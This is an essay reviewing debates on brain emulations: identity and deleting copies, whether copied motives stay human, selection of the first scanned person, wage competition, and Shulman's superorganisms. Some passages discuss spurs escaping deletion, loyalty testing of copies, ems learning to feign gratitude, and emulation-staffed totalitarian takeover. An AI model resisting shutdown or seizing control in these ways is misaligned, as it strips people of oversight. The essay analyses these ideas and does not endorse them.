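In the second argument, 1% of Dave's brain is replaced each month with a circuit that works exactly the same way. Dave surely survives the first month, and the second, and after 100 months he is entirely electronic. The process could instead take hours or seconds, and there is no obvious difference between a very fast replacement and an instant one. So Dave should survive instant uploading as well.

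The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument must fail. Chalmers thinks the best reply to the first argument is that Dave splits and survives as both beings, in Parfit's sense, although he is not strictly identical to either. He thinks the best reply to the second is that the person survives because of the intermediate stages, which instant uploading lacks. His instinct is that people would survive uploading, but he would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain to upload him.

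The first argument is much weaker for an em that already exists. When an em makes a copy, neither of the two has the original brain, as BioDave does, and both can run from the same file on the same kind of machine, so neither has a better claim to be the original. This makes it easier to believe that the em survives as both copies at the moment of the split, but it doesn't settle what one of them loses when it ends an hour later.

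In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) warns against judging identity by psychological continuity alone, and compares identity with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, people in some societies might reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as its father and being accepted as such. Genetics then supplied a further fact, which many people and courts now care about. Kent thinks a future theory of consciousness might do the same for identity, for instance by giving reasons to identify a person with only one successor, however many perfect copies exist.

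### What philosophers answer

The PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers includes a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. In 2020, some participants also answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 38% | 31% | 31% |
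| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The fall in optimism about the teletransporter may not be real, because the 2020 survey covered a much broader group of philosophers and counted skipped questions differently. The difference between the 2020 answers on the teletransporter and on uploading is more informative. About 1,000 philosophers answered the uploading question, and almost twice as many chose death as survival.

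General theories of identity partly explain the answers. Chalmers reports that in 2009, supporters of a psychological view chose survival over death in the teletransporter case by 67% to 22%, while supporters of a biological view chose death by 70% to 12%. In 2020 the psychological view was the most popular theory of identity, at 43.7%, yet far fewer respondents thought that people survive uploading. Some respondents may doubt that a computer could be conscious. An em sure of its own consciousness would not share that doubt, so the teletransporter answers may be a better guide to how ems would think. Neither question covers ending one copy while another continues.

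### What an em would agree to

Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember". He also points out in *Shulman On Superorgs* that an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including what resources it starts with and that it will end when it can no longer pay to live.

However, the spur that ends differs slightly from the em that agreed to it. The spur remembers agreeing, but it also has an hour of experience that nobody else will ever have, and it now knows that it is the spur. An em that regarded the hour as a small loss would probably keep the agreement. One that came to see the end as its own death might try to escape, which Shulman expects of ems who care mainly about themselves.

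Even a selfish em would have a reason to prevent this. Shulman imagines an em, A, that cares equally about its two future copies, B and C, and about nobody else. If B and C each care only about themselves, they may fight over resources, making A's wishes for both of them harder to fulfill. A would therefore want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

Some ems might accept deletion even if they believed it was death. Shulman compares them to a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He adds that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, might approve of replacing one em with another that would do more good. If enough ems were willing to sacrifice themselves for their group's aims, they could form what Shulman calls superorganisms.

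An em that refused deletion could ask its employer to store each spur instead. At the illustrative prices used earlier, running an em at 1,000 times human speed costs $10,000 an hour, and keeping a mind in memory costs one cent an hour. An em that worked entirely through one-hour spurs would produce 24,000 of them every clock day. After six weeks there would be about a million, and storing them would cost as much as running the em. Cheaper archives, or files that recorded only the changes since copying, would reduce the storage cost considerably. But it is unclear how much better off a stored spur would be than a deleted one if nobody ever intended to run it.

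The philosophers' doubts would probably do little to limit the use of spurs. People who think uploading is death are unlikely to volunteer for a destructive scan, and employers can choose volunteers who don't mind ending a copy. Since one willing person could be copied into a million workers, a view that was rare among humans could be nearly universal among ems. Because the ems would have been selected for this view, their agreement would be poor evidence that deletion did them no harm.

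Even if every spur agreed to its end, there would still be a moral question about whether the number of copies matters. Kent asks whether running the same person's life N times, identically in every detail, is N times as valuable as running it once, or no more valuable. Kent's example requires isolated computers that feed each copy exactly the same inputs, whereas working spurs would do different tasks. So even if exact repeats add no value, it would take a further argument to show that a million spurs spending almost the same hour matter little more than one.

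## The motives an em would start with

Whether an em kept its agreement to end after an hour or tried to escape would depend on what it wanted. Most people who write about ems expect them to want what humans want, because a faithful emulation would start with the desires, loyalties, fears and moral sense copied from the scanned person. If a woman loved her brother, feared heights and thought lying was wrong, her em would too.

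This inheritance claim applies only to a faithful copy, and strictly only at the moment the em starts running. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that an em begins as an exact replica of the original personality, including its values, and that its own experiences then change it. Even if the claim holds, the em starts with one particular person's motives, which may not be good.

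When Horgan asked Hanson where artificial intelligences would get their desires, Hanson answered that ems would inherit theirs from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans" and would keep them "even when those desires are no longer functional". Hunger, for example, makes people eat before they starve. An em can't starve, but it would still feel hungry if its builders copied the brain cells that produce hunger and gave it a simulated stomach. It might also envy a neighbour's house, even though a house in virtual reality would cost very little.

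De novo AI has no such inheritance. Hanson told Horgan that people who write a program can encode its desires explicitly. Developers who train a system have less control, because they can only reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. The system may pursue something they didn't intend, and its goals need not resemble anyone's. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) identifies two problems in giving a de novo AI human values. Its developers must find out how to give an AI any chosen set of values, and they must specify values such as fairness in a form the AI can use. The builders of an em would avoid both problems by copying someone who already cared about fairness. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) writes that with an emulation "we kinda know what we're getting".

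### Fidelity over months

A person's motives depend both on the brain's present state and on the rules by which it changes. A father's love for his daughter presumably lies in connections that a good scan would record. How that love responds to a quarrel, an apology or a long absence depends on the rules by which those connections slowly change, and these rules are poorly understood. An em built from an accurate scan but given the wrong rules would start out loving the daughter, and might then stop for reasons that would never have affected the father.

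A test lasting a few minutes would not reveal this. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* doesn't require a minimal brain emulation to learn. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says scientists have no consensus on what counts as a "good enough" emulation.

Small errors could add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the wrong rules weaken an attachment by 0.1% in each day the em experiences. After n days,

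remaining strength = 0.999^n

Nobody would notice the change in a week, but the attachment would fall to 69% of its original strength after a year and to less than 3% after ten years. An em running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience those ten years in under four days. If the errors strengthened the attachment as often as they weakened it, they would mostly cancel, and the typical change after ten years would be only about 6%. A small error that always weakens the attachment can therefore do more harm than a larger one that varies in direction.

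Eth argues that minor mistakes in an emulation may be tolerable, because the brain is resilient to small disturbances. People remain recognisably themselves through fevers and sleepless nights. But some of that resilience probably comes from slow processes that return the brain to its normal state, and the builders would have to copy those correctly too.

An employer could avoid most of the drift by restarting the em from its first file every morning, but the em would lose everything it had learned since that file was made. A spur that runs for only an hour would also have little time to drift. The danger is greatest for ems with long careers, such as managers and researchers, whom employers keep for their accumulated experience.

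### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Builders who don't know the slow rules may try to train a substitute. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will probably never be possible to record the activity of individual cells across a living human brain, for physical and ethical reasons. A team could instead put an adjustable component where the unknown rule should be and let a machine-learning program adjust it until the whole emulation behaved well. Researchers already do something similar when they fit models of the fruit fly's brain to the fly's behaviour or to performance on a task.

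Critics of brain emulation research argue that this method would produce a capable mind that grows less human the longer it runs. Many learning rules could make a mind competent, but far fewer would make it learn as a human does. Builders who train for usefulness will find a rule that works, but they have no particular reason to expect it to be the human one. They could train the emulation to imitate people instead, but language models already imitate people quite well without generalising to new situations as people do.

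Such an emulation might behave like the original at first, while the copied connections still determined most of what it did, but the trained rules would gradually rewrite those connections. Suppose a colleague often helps the em with difficult jobs. The original person would have come to like and trust her, but under the trained rules the em might learn only that thanking her leads to more help. The em would thank her in either case, and the difference would show only when she needed help herself and could no longer help the em.

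The seriousness of this problem depends on what the builders train and what they train it to match. Zanichelli and colleagues propose measuring both structure and activity in small animals, learning how one predicts the other, and using the result to fill in larger brains. The missing parts would then have to match biological measurements as well as produce useful behaviour. Researchers have found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, which is some evidence that this can work. But a synapse's current strength doesn't show how it will change later. A team that relied on animal data would also have to guess at whatever makes human motives different from a mouse's. A trained component that estimates the strength of a synapse seems much less worrying than one that determines what the em learns from experience.

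The same critics worry that ordinary AI developers would use unfinished emulation methods, but their argument about motives doesn't depend on this.

### Hormones, a body and company

A map of the brain's wiring also leaves out much of the chemistry behind people's moods and drives. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, points to serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that change how neurons respond. Some can switch a whole circuit on or off. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, such chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. Hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs also affect the brain, and researchers have linked testosterone and cortisol to aggression. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing the wiring. An em built from the wiring alone might therefore have the person's memories but not their temperament.

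The builders would have to supply the missing hormones by simulating the glands or setting the levels themselves. Two ems started from the same file might then differ in how easily they lost their temper if their operators chose different settings. The builders could aim for the person's usual levels, but they would have to measure these before the scan, since hormone levels vary with time of day, age and health.

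Mandelbaum considers the lack of a body a smaller obstacle. Some philosophers hold that the body is part of the mind, so a brain alone could not think normally. But anyone able to copy a whole brain could presumably also simulate a body and surroundings for it, which is far easier.

Providing the right company would be harder. Most of the people the first ems loved would still be living at human speed. An em running at 1,000 times that speed would wait 19 years between weekly phone calls from its husband. Its love for him, even if copied perfectly, might fade as a human's might after 19 years of silence. Feygin and colleagues recommend uploading several people at the start, partly so that none of them goes through the experience alone. That would help with loneliness, but the ems might then form their strongest new loyalties to one another.

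Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) warn in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that a copied brain may behave in unintended ways if it receives different inputs from the original. They compare this to identical twins, who have the same genes but can lead very different lives. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for ems, because an em would begin with an adult's memories and habits, while twins start to diverge at birth.

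### The Steering Subsystem

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains human motives by dividing the brain into machinery that learns and a "Steering Subsystem" that contains innate drives (Future of Life Institute podcast, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, 2025). The learning machinery includes the cortex, the brain's large folded outer layer, which seems to use broadly the same learning method throughout. The Steering Subsystem includes the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, and produces drives such as hunger and the desire for company. Roughly, the learning machinery works out what is happening and what may happen next, while the Steering Subsystem marks some outcomes as good and others as bad. These signals shape what the learning machinery comes to pursue.

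Suppose a toddler sees another child crying. Her learning machinery lets her recognise the crying and learn, by trial and error, that offering a toy stops it. But knowing how to stop the crying gives her no reason to do so. On Byrnes's theory, her concern ultimately depends on innate social drives.

Someone who copied only the learning machinery might therefore get a mind that understood compassion but didn't feel it. It could describe what a kind person would do, and might even behave kindly for a while, because the cortex stores habits the person formed out of compassion. But the builders would have to replace the missing drives with some other signal of success. If they rewarded the program for finishing work quickly, it would gradually learn to treat other people as aids or obstacles to its work.

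A project might copy the cortex first for practical reasons. The cortex is fairly uniform, so a good model of one small patch might be usable in many places. The Steering Subsystem, by contrast, has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, and scientists carefully study only about ten more of these groups each year. At that rate, studying 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Marblestone and Payne note in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that scientists have mapped cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex in great detail, but these pieces don't include the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

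According to a reader's summary of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes supports connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, partly because he expects it to reveal more about the brain's system of reward and motivation than about how the brain learns. The builders of an em wouldn't need to know which neurons produce compassion, as long as they copied all of them correctly. But they would need good models of thousands of unusual groups of cells, and couldn't reuse the same few models. If Byrnes is right, an em's kindness depends most on the reward and motivation system, where such shortcuts are least likely to work.

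### Choosing whom to scan

A perfect copy of a cruel person would also be cruel. Eth writes that an emulation would have compassion and other human values only to the extent that the scanned person has them. Mineault and colleagues add that a simple copy of the human brain would reproduce its weaknesses as well as its strengths, including people's tendency to favour their own family, race or political side. Several writers have therefore considered how to choose the first person to scan.

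Feygin and colleagues suggest a process for choosing whom to upload, based partly on how NASA selected its first astronauts. Candidates would have to be volunteers between 21 and 65, with no serious brain injury, no conviction for a violent crime and no diagnosis of certain psychiatric disorders. Members of the research team and their relatives could not apply, because they might feel pressured to volunteer. The project would first collect applications from around the world, each with a short essay on why the applicant wanted to be uploaded. Applicants who met the basic requirements would then take a deliberately long and tedious set of personality tests. Finally, a small group would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so the researchers could see how they behaved when they were not trying to impress anyone.

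The ideal candidate would be friendly, charitable and good at understanding other people, with a strong concern for everyone's welfare and little interest in power. Feygin and colleagues would also like the first em to be an expert in AI, and would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers at once in case one of them turned out badly.

Living together seems the most useful part of the process, because it is harder to fake kindness for months than on a questionnaire. The diagnoses are a much cruder filter, since they could exclude a very kind person with bipolar disorder and admit a ruthless person with no diagnosis. The process might also attract some of the wrong people. Feygin and colleagues describe a form of immortality as the main benefit to the volunteer. The volunteer would also gain a place in history, which could appeal strongly to ambitious people.

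An example shows why a project might prefer to scan a team. Suppose that one applicant in 100 would abuse great power, and that screening catches nine in ten of these while wrongly rejecting few of the others. About one in 1,000 of the people who pass would then be dangerous. If the project scans only one person, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that every em in the world shares the same dangerous character. If it scans 20, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises to about 2%, but the others may be able to restrain them.

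Eth is fairly optimistic about who the first ems would be. He argues that more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, especially with so much at stake, and that the public would probably debate the choice. He also thinks psychology and psychiatry could help people detect antisocial tendencies in an em, because it would have a human kind of mind. But he concedes that unethical people may have the means to upload themselves, and that market forces could later outweigh any preference for good character. Even at the beginning, a private company might choose a famous scientist who was dying of a disease that left the mind intact, or a punctual and loyal worker who didn't mind being switched off, rather than look for the most ethical person.

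Good conduct among equals also may not predict how someone would behave with great power. During the months of living together, every candidate would depend on the approval of people who could send them home. A person who shared the food fairly might do so from a sense of justice, or only because the others would object to anything else. Both motives lead to the same behaviour until nobody can object. The first em might soon be that powerful, because humanity probably couldn't keep up with its many fast copies, as Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* explains.

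Given this objection, it seems optimistic to assume that screening catches nine dangerous people in ten. A project could give more weight to how candidates have used power. Feygin and colleagues consider how countries and the United Nations choose judges and secretaries-general, and they admire qualities such as impartiality and moral authority. A judge who has been fair for 30 years has at least had chances to be unfair. But appeal courts, newspapers and colleagues keep watch on judges, so their records still don't show how they would act without that oversight. Mineault and colleagues doubt that even an exemplary person such as Gandhi would make a straightforward template.

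### Whether an em would want anything

Mandelbaum raises the possibility that an em would have no motives at all. He argues that desire seems to involve feeling. A person who wants a drink, for example, normally feels thirsty. According to the biological theory of consciousness, which he considers unproven but a serious candidate, feelings depend on the particular biology of the brain. If that is true, and nothing can have desires without feelings, a computer model of a brain would not want anything.

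An em without desires might not have beliefs either. On many philosophical accounts, a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to cause action, as when a thirsty person goes to the kitchen because they believe there is water there. Mandelbaum concludes that uploads without beliefs and desires would be "giant calculators", and that their owners would not know how to get them to do anything. Money, threats and appeals to conscience wouldn't work, so the owners would have to study the uploads' workings in detail to change what they did. That would remove one of the main attractions of copying a brain without understanding it.

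Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a post on his blog, that an em by definition responds to its inputs as the original person would, so an employer could train, instruct and reward it in the same ways. He argued that employers today don't know, and don't need to know, whether their workers' motives are real or fake. He also wrote that almost everyone who discussed emulation had already expected that a wiring diagram would not be enough.

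One of Mandelbaum's former students objected in the comments that Hanson had misread the paper, though the student also thought the paper's argument probably failed. Mandelbaum asks whether a copy of someone's wiring would still be that person if the copy were "a sickly sloth" and the original were full of energy. Such a copy would behave differently, so Hanson's definition of an em would exclude it.

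The objection is fair, and a copy of the wiring alone might well be listless or erratic. Modeling the brain's chemistry too could fix this, but by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates it would take ten million times as much computing power as modeling a network of spiking neurons. Mandelbaum adds that if the model had to be accurate down to individual molecules, whole brain emulation would look entirely unfeasible even in the medium to long term.

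It is hard to see how a lack of feeling alone could stop a complete model from acting. Suppose every model cell sends the same signals the original cell would have sent. When the person would have reached for a glass of water, the model sends the same commands to its simulated arm, and the arm moves. If the biological theory is true, the em isn't really thirsty, which may matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it. But it would still drink the water and go to great lengths to protect the person's children.

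## How competition could change what ems want

A faithful em would start with the wants of the person it was copied from, but employers would decide whom to copy and how often. Their choices could change what most ems want without changing any one em's mind. If half of the first ems loved long holidays and half preferred to work, and employers copied the second group 1,000 times as often, only about one em in 1,000 would love long holidays. Experience and deliberate editing could change ems' motives further. Hanson's economic model is the usual starting point for working out how far this might go.

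### Why wages would fall to the cost of a computer

Hanson looks at a time after the first upheaval, when firms compete freely and governments regulate little. In his 2012 talk, he said that competitive markets make the best reference point because economists predict them better than anything else, and that he was not claiming governments shouldn't or wouldn't intervene. He also treats each em as a black box that an employer can use whole or not at all, so nobody can combine one em's ear for music with another's patience.

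In such a market, anyone who owns a trained em can get another for the price of running it. Let w be what an hour of the em's work earns and c the cost of the computer, energy and cooling for that hour. While w is greater than c, an extra copy makes a profit, so owners keep copying. The new copies compete for the same jobs and push w down until

w = c

Suppose, as before, that an em costs about $10 an hour to run, and that its work at first pays $50 an hour. If the wage falls inversely with the square root of the number of ems, it reaches $10 once there are 25 times as many. If computers then get cheaper, owners make more copies and the wage falls with the cost. Shulman adds that the demand for computers would also raise their price, so wages and costs would meet somewhere in between.

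Wages are harder to push down for humans than for ems, because people can refuse very low pay and it takes about 20 years to raise a replacement. An employer of ems needs only one skilled worker who accepts the pay, because copies of that worker can fill the whole industry. Biological humans would then have to accept the same wage or stop working. Hanson thinks only a drastic worldwide intervention could prevent this, but he expects people who own shares or land to grow rich along with the em economy. People without assets, charity or government support would probably starve.

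For an em, subsistence means paying for computing time. A virtual mansion costs very little, but an hour spent relaxing in it takes as much computing as an hour of work. If computing costs $10 an hour, an em that works 12 hours in every 24 must earn $20 per hour of work to cover the full day. One that works 16 hours needs only $15, so it can charge less for equally good work.

Hanson describes a way around this apparently strong pressure against leisure. A plumber wakes up and makes 1,000 copies of himself, and each does a two-hour job. All but one then end, and the last has the rest of the day off. The next morning he remembers only two hours of work, and so will all the copies he makes that day. Yet about 99% of the copies' hours are spent working. An employer can therefore afford a plumber who loves his free time, as long as the jobs are short and the copies don't need to learn from them.

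### Clans and their character

An employer who can copy anyone has little reason to copy the second-best candidate. Hanson expects firms to choose a few hundred people out of seven billion for their intelligence, conscientiousness and ability to adapt, and to make trillions of copies of them. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, he allows for perhaps 1,000 originals. The copies of one person form a clan, and if a trillion ems came from 500 people, the average clan would have two billion members.

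Hanson thinks clans would be natural units for finance, legal liability and political representation. Clans would also know their members extremely well. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, imagines an em who wants to ask someone out and looks up how often other copies of her have said yes to other copies of him. Clan members might also pool their pensions. If 1,000 copies each saved $10, one chosen at random could retire on $10,000 while the other 999 ended.

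*Hanson's Predictions*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, checks five randomly chosen pages of his colleague Hanson's book. On one, Hanson writes that ems from large clans would feel secure in their identity because billions of "super-twins" would be available to talk or help. Among other clans, they might feel like expatriates. To hold its members together, a clan might discourage open disagreement and dwell on their shared early memories.

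In daily life an em would mostly deal with its team. The team would include members of several clans, but seldom two copies of the same person. Hanson expects employers to copy successful teams whole, so that nobody loses friends or lovers, and to end or retire all of a team's members together. An em could therefore be torn between its team and its clan, for instance if the clan wanted to move it to a better-paid team of strangers.

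Hanson infers that the typical em would work longer and sleep less than people do today, and would have passed loyalty tests. It would rarely meet a child, because an employer who needed a new kind of worker could copy an adult and retrain it. It might also live among far more ems of one sex than the other, depending on which was in greater demand.

Hanson infers that ems would have values closer to those of farming societies than to ours. He thinks that foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, have much in common with rich liberals today, and that subsistence farmers resemble poor conservatives. On this theory, industry made people rich enough to drift back towards forager values, and ems, being poor again, would drift back towards farmer values. They would be more conformist and communal than people in rich countries, and many would be religious.

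Caplan objects that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, and rich people tend to be socially liberal but economically conservative. Hanson replies that he meant the well-documented differences between rich and poor nations. Even if those differences are real, it is unclear which part of poverty causes them. Poor farmers face hunger, disease and early death, and depend on their neighbours when a harvest fails. An em on subsistence wages, by contrast, is never hungry and may live in a virtual palace. If hunger and danger are what make poor people conservative, low wages alone may not make ems conservative.

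### An economy that doubles every month

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, while Hanson assumes that his em economy would double every month. Today a second machine is little use without a second person to operate it, but once factories can make the workers too, the economy can grow as fast as factories can reproduce themselves.

Hanson estimates that time in several ways. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Ordinary machine shops take one to three months to make machines worth as much as the ones they contain. He also extrapolates from history. Growth sped up greatly when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and a third jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between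 a week and a month.

The historical estimate depends heavily on the size of the jump. Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status* describes each earlier jump as more than fiftyfold. A fiftyfold jump would give a doubling time of 3.6 months, and a doubling time of one month would require a 180-fold jump. The estimate also rests on only two past jumps, which are very little evidence for a third.

Caplan calls Hanson's claim that the economy would double every month his "single craziest claim" and would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. He expects bottlenecks in zoning, regulation, natural resources and any task that still needs a human. For example, a printer that can copy itself in five weeks doesn't help much if the site for the new one takes a year to approve. Hanson answered that sceptics could have said the same before farming and industry, and that a city that cleared the obstacles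 might soon dominate the world. Caplan (2016) replied that faster growth means overcoming an accelerating series of such obstacles.

Caplan's objection is a good reason to doubt the one-month doubling time, but the wage argument doesn't depend on it. Wages would fall to subsistence even if the economy doubled only every five years, as long as owners could add ems faster than the demand for labour grew. Fast growth matters more for how soon the effects would appear in calendar time.

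### Minds taken apart

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers what could happen if, unlike in Hanson's model, people learned to separate the functions of a mind and trade them. Suppose a firm isolates the part of an em that does arithmetic, improves it and rents it out. An em that keeps its own arithmetic part is then paying to run a slower version than it could rent. It saves money by deleting that part and renting the better one when it needs to do its accounts. Later it does the same with the part that finds the right words, and perhaps eventually with the part that makes plans.

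An em might prefer to do all its own mental work rather than buy some of it from specialists, but at subsistence wages it could not afford the inefficiency. If competition kept eliminating such ems, there might eventually be no complete minds left, only specialised components that hire one another. Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that none of these components would be conscious, even though the economy as a whole would be more productive than ever.

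The outcome could be bleak even if the workers stayed conscious. Bostrom suggests that people may joke, dance and make art partly because these activities once showed others how healthy or clever they were. Employers could test an em's abilities directly, so the em would have less need to show off. An em that had lost its interest in play would then do the same work in less computing time. Shulman warns that competition might largely eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience.

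This result could come about without anyone wanting it, because each deletion saves somebody money. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, could reliably control such evolution.

The economic part of the argument is simple, but the argument assumes that one skill can be separated cleanly from the rest of a mind. That may be as hard as merging two copies, and for the same reason. In the comments below Caplan's review, Hanson told a reader, Tom West, that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be cut out while the rest keeps working. West replied that anyone able to emulate a brain would probably understand its components very well and would have an unlimited supply of copies to experiment on. If West is right, the ems that Hanson treats as black boxes might not remain so for long.

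### Ems that would die for their group

Shulman argues that competition would lead to a world dominated by superorganisms, whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. His argument does not depend on separable modules.

He first claims that self-sacrifice makes ems more productive. Ems that accept deletion can do every short task from a file saved at their peak, which raises output once. They can also take part in experiments that raise it repeatedly. A superorganism could teach a million copies of an em by different methods, keep the most able one as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. It could alter other copies in ways that imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these would probably end up impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments are practical only if the superorganism can delete the failed copies and reuse their computers.

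Shulman argues that a superorganism could keep its members' motives stable. It could test copies of a saved state in staged situations and watch their software directly to learn exactly what they were loyal to. For example, a bank might leave 1,000 copies of a clerk alone with unguarded money, and then employ only fresh copies from the same file. Each would agree to end before its experiences could change its loyalties.

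The argument also requires that suitable people exist. Some people think losing a copy is no worse than forgetting an evening, and others might accept death for a cause. Either reason would be enough for Shulman's argument, and he expects that training could strengthen people's initial willingness.

At subsistence wages, even a small advantage would be decisive. Suppose a superorganism earns $10.50 from an hour of computing and everyone else earns $10. It can keep making copies until the rent for that hour reaches $10.50. The others then lose 50 cents for every hour they run, and they can't keep running unless they have savings.

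A group that improved its ems would also need to stop others from making pirate copies. Shulman thinks the temptation to pirate would be unprecedented, because labour would be a far larger part of a firm's costs than any program is today. Courts might help, but a superorganism with stable shared values could choose to limit how much it copies itself, keeping its profits high enough to pay for more experiments.

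A government might forbid all this. But if superorganisms made an economy grow faster, a country that banned them could within months fall far behind one that allowed them. Shulman expects some countries to drop their bans for that reason and others to lose power to rivals.

Last, he considers a possible war between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care mainly about themselves. Either could completely destroy the other by striking first, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. The self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death if they attacked, so the threat of retaliation deters them. The superorganisms would see the loss as no worse than the deletions of an ordinary working day, and could replace the dead on new hardware built with the spoils. If their population doubled every month, it would recover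 in a little over three months.

Shulman concludes from these premises that superorganisms would come to predominate unless some form of global governance prevented it. The war example supports this less than it seems to, because it assumes that retaliation would leave the saved files and enough industry intact, and an enemy who understood superorganisms would target both.

Shulman concludes that ems would make it easier for a group with bad values to take over. The group could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of copies of one trusted em, replacing each copy before its opinions drifted. It could also assign a watcher to every resident. This might produce a totalitarian state that never ended.

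The other conclusion is that the same abilities could help solve global coordination problems, since rivals could trust each other's promises more. Suppose two states agree not to build a certain weapon. Each contributes copies of a trusted em to joint inspection teams, which can go anywhere in either country. Any inspector can report a violation, but the team's outgoing messages must be short and public, so nobody can smuggle out a secret. After the visit, the inspectors return to their saved states and forget what they saw. Enough such agreements could together form a singleton able to stop the competition that Bostrom feared. Shulman hopes that careful selection of the first ems would give such a singleton more humane values.

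### Contracts instead of shared values

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of these gains at much lower cost. Farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, without anyone having to be devoted to a group. Terms that an em accepts before copying itself could likewise replace devotion. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft or enslavement by other clans, and applying the same legal system within a clan would add little cost.

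Shared values are hard to maintain. Hanson points out that the parts of one brain want the same things much more than the members of a family do, and that a team is more united than a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values tend to diverge, and finding and removing every difference could take a lot of work. Even people with identical values can get in each other's way. Evolution has already made humans good at belonging to loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that more loyalty would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

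Hanson's strongest economic point is that a superorganism loses specialised skill if it keeps restarting all its members from one file. If it lets them live long enough to specialise, they have time to diverge. Suppose that theft, supervision and lawsuits use up 3% of output in a clan that relies on contracts, while giving up specialisation would reduce output by 10%. The clan then does better with contracts, though it would do better as a superorganism if the numbers were reversed. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they would differ between tasks such as checking invoices and designing aircraft. Hanson concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would find it easier to coordinate, but he sees no reason for this to spread across a whole civilisation.

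One of Hanson's readers pointed out that superorganisms may need less agreement than he supposes. Members could have different values as long as each put a particular hierarchy's orders above its own life. That would reduce the disadvantage of shared values, although somebody would still have to check that members stayed obedient. Hanson's reply is also less convincing about war than about work, because no court can enforce a contract between two powers that can destroy each other.

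### How docile and how free

Hanson and Shulman both assume that employers would copy talented people with recognisable human personalities. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson bases his predictions about how ems would live mainly on how people live, so copying such unusual people would undermine many of them.

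Caplan (2016) also thinks most ems would effectively be slaves. He argues that most people would not see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either, and that humans would at first control whom to copy and the conditions the copies woke up in. An owner could start a few dozen copies and threaten them with death to find out how well they could work. Every later copy would then have to do as well or suffer terrible pain. Caplan sees little danger of a revolt, since employers would choose ems for their docility. He doubts that ems would be conscious, so he regards this as good news for humans, who would be rich and safe.

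Masters in the past didn't know what their slaves were capable of. Caplan notes that an owner who threatens to execute everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile must execute 90% of his workforce. An owner of em copies doesn't have this problem, because he knows what the same mind has already achieved. As evidence that fear can also motivate creative work, Caplan cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and quickly produced a bomb. It is hard to know how much the fear contributed, because the scientists also had stolen American designs, and the most successful received money, country houses and medals.

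In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson responds by reviewing the economics of slavery. Owners used pain and close control mainly for simple work such as rowing galleys, mining silver or picking cotton. When a job required judgement or care, motivation mattered more, so owners often let slaves decide how to do it and keep part of their earnings. Most em jobs would be complex, so Hanson expects ordinary employment or debt to be more efficient than full control. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, and that the first ems would be successful professionals who volunteered in a world where slavery was illegal.

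Hanson also argues that slaves have usually been a minority, making up about 10% of people in the Roman Empire and the American South, and about 0.3% of the world today. Hansen (2016) replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of the review's statements were wrong and others open to dispute. The figure for the South is certainly too low, since about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved in 1860. They were still a minority, but the correction shows that slavery could dominate a large and profitable part of an economy with well-developed markets.

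The subsistence-wage model provides a better argument against slavery than the historical percentages do. If a free em earns $10.01 an hour and costs $10 to run, an owner who enslaves it saves one cent an hour, which wouldn't pay for much guarding. Slavery would be profitable only if fear made the em work better. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, doubts that human owners could check on their ems. If they looked in once a day, an ordinary em would live through three or four years between inspections. They would need em overseers, who might sympathise with the workers.

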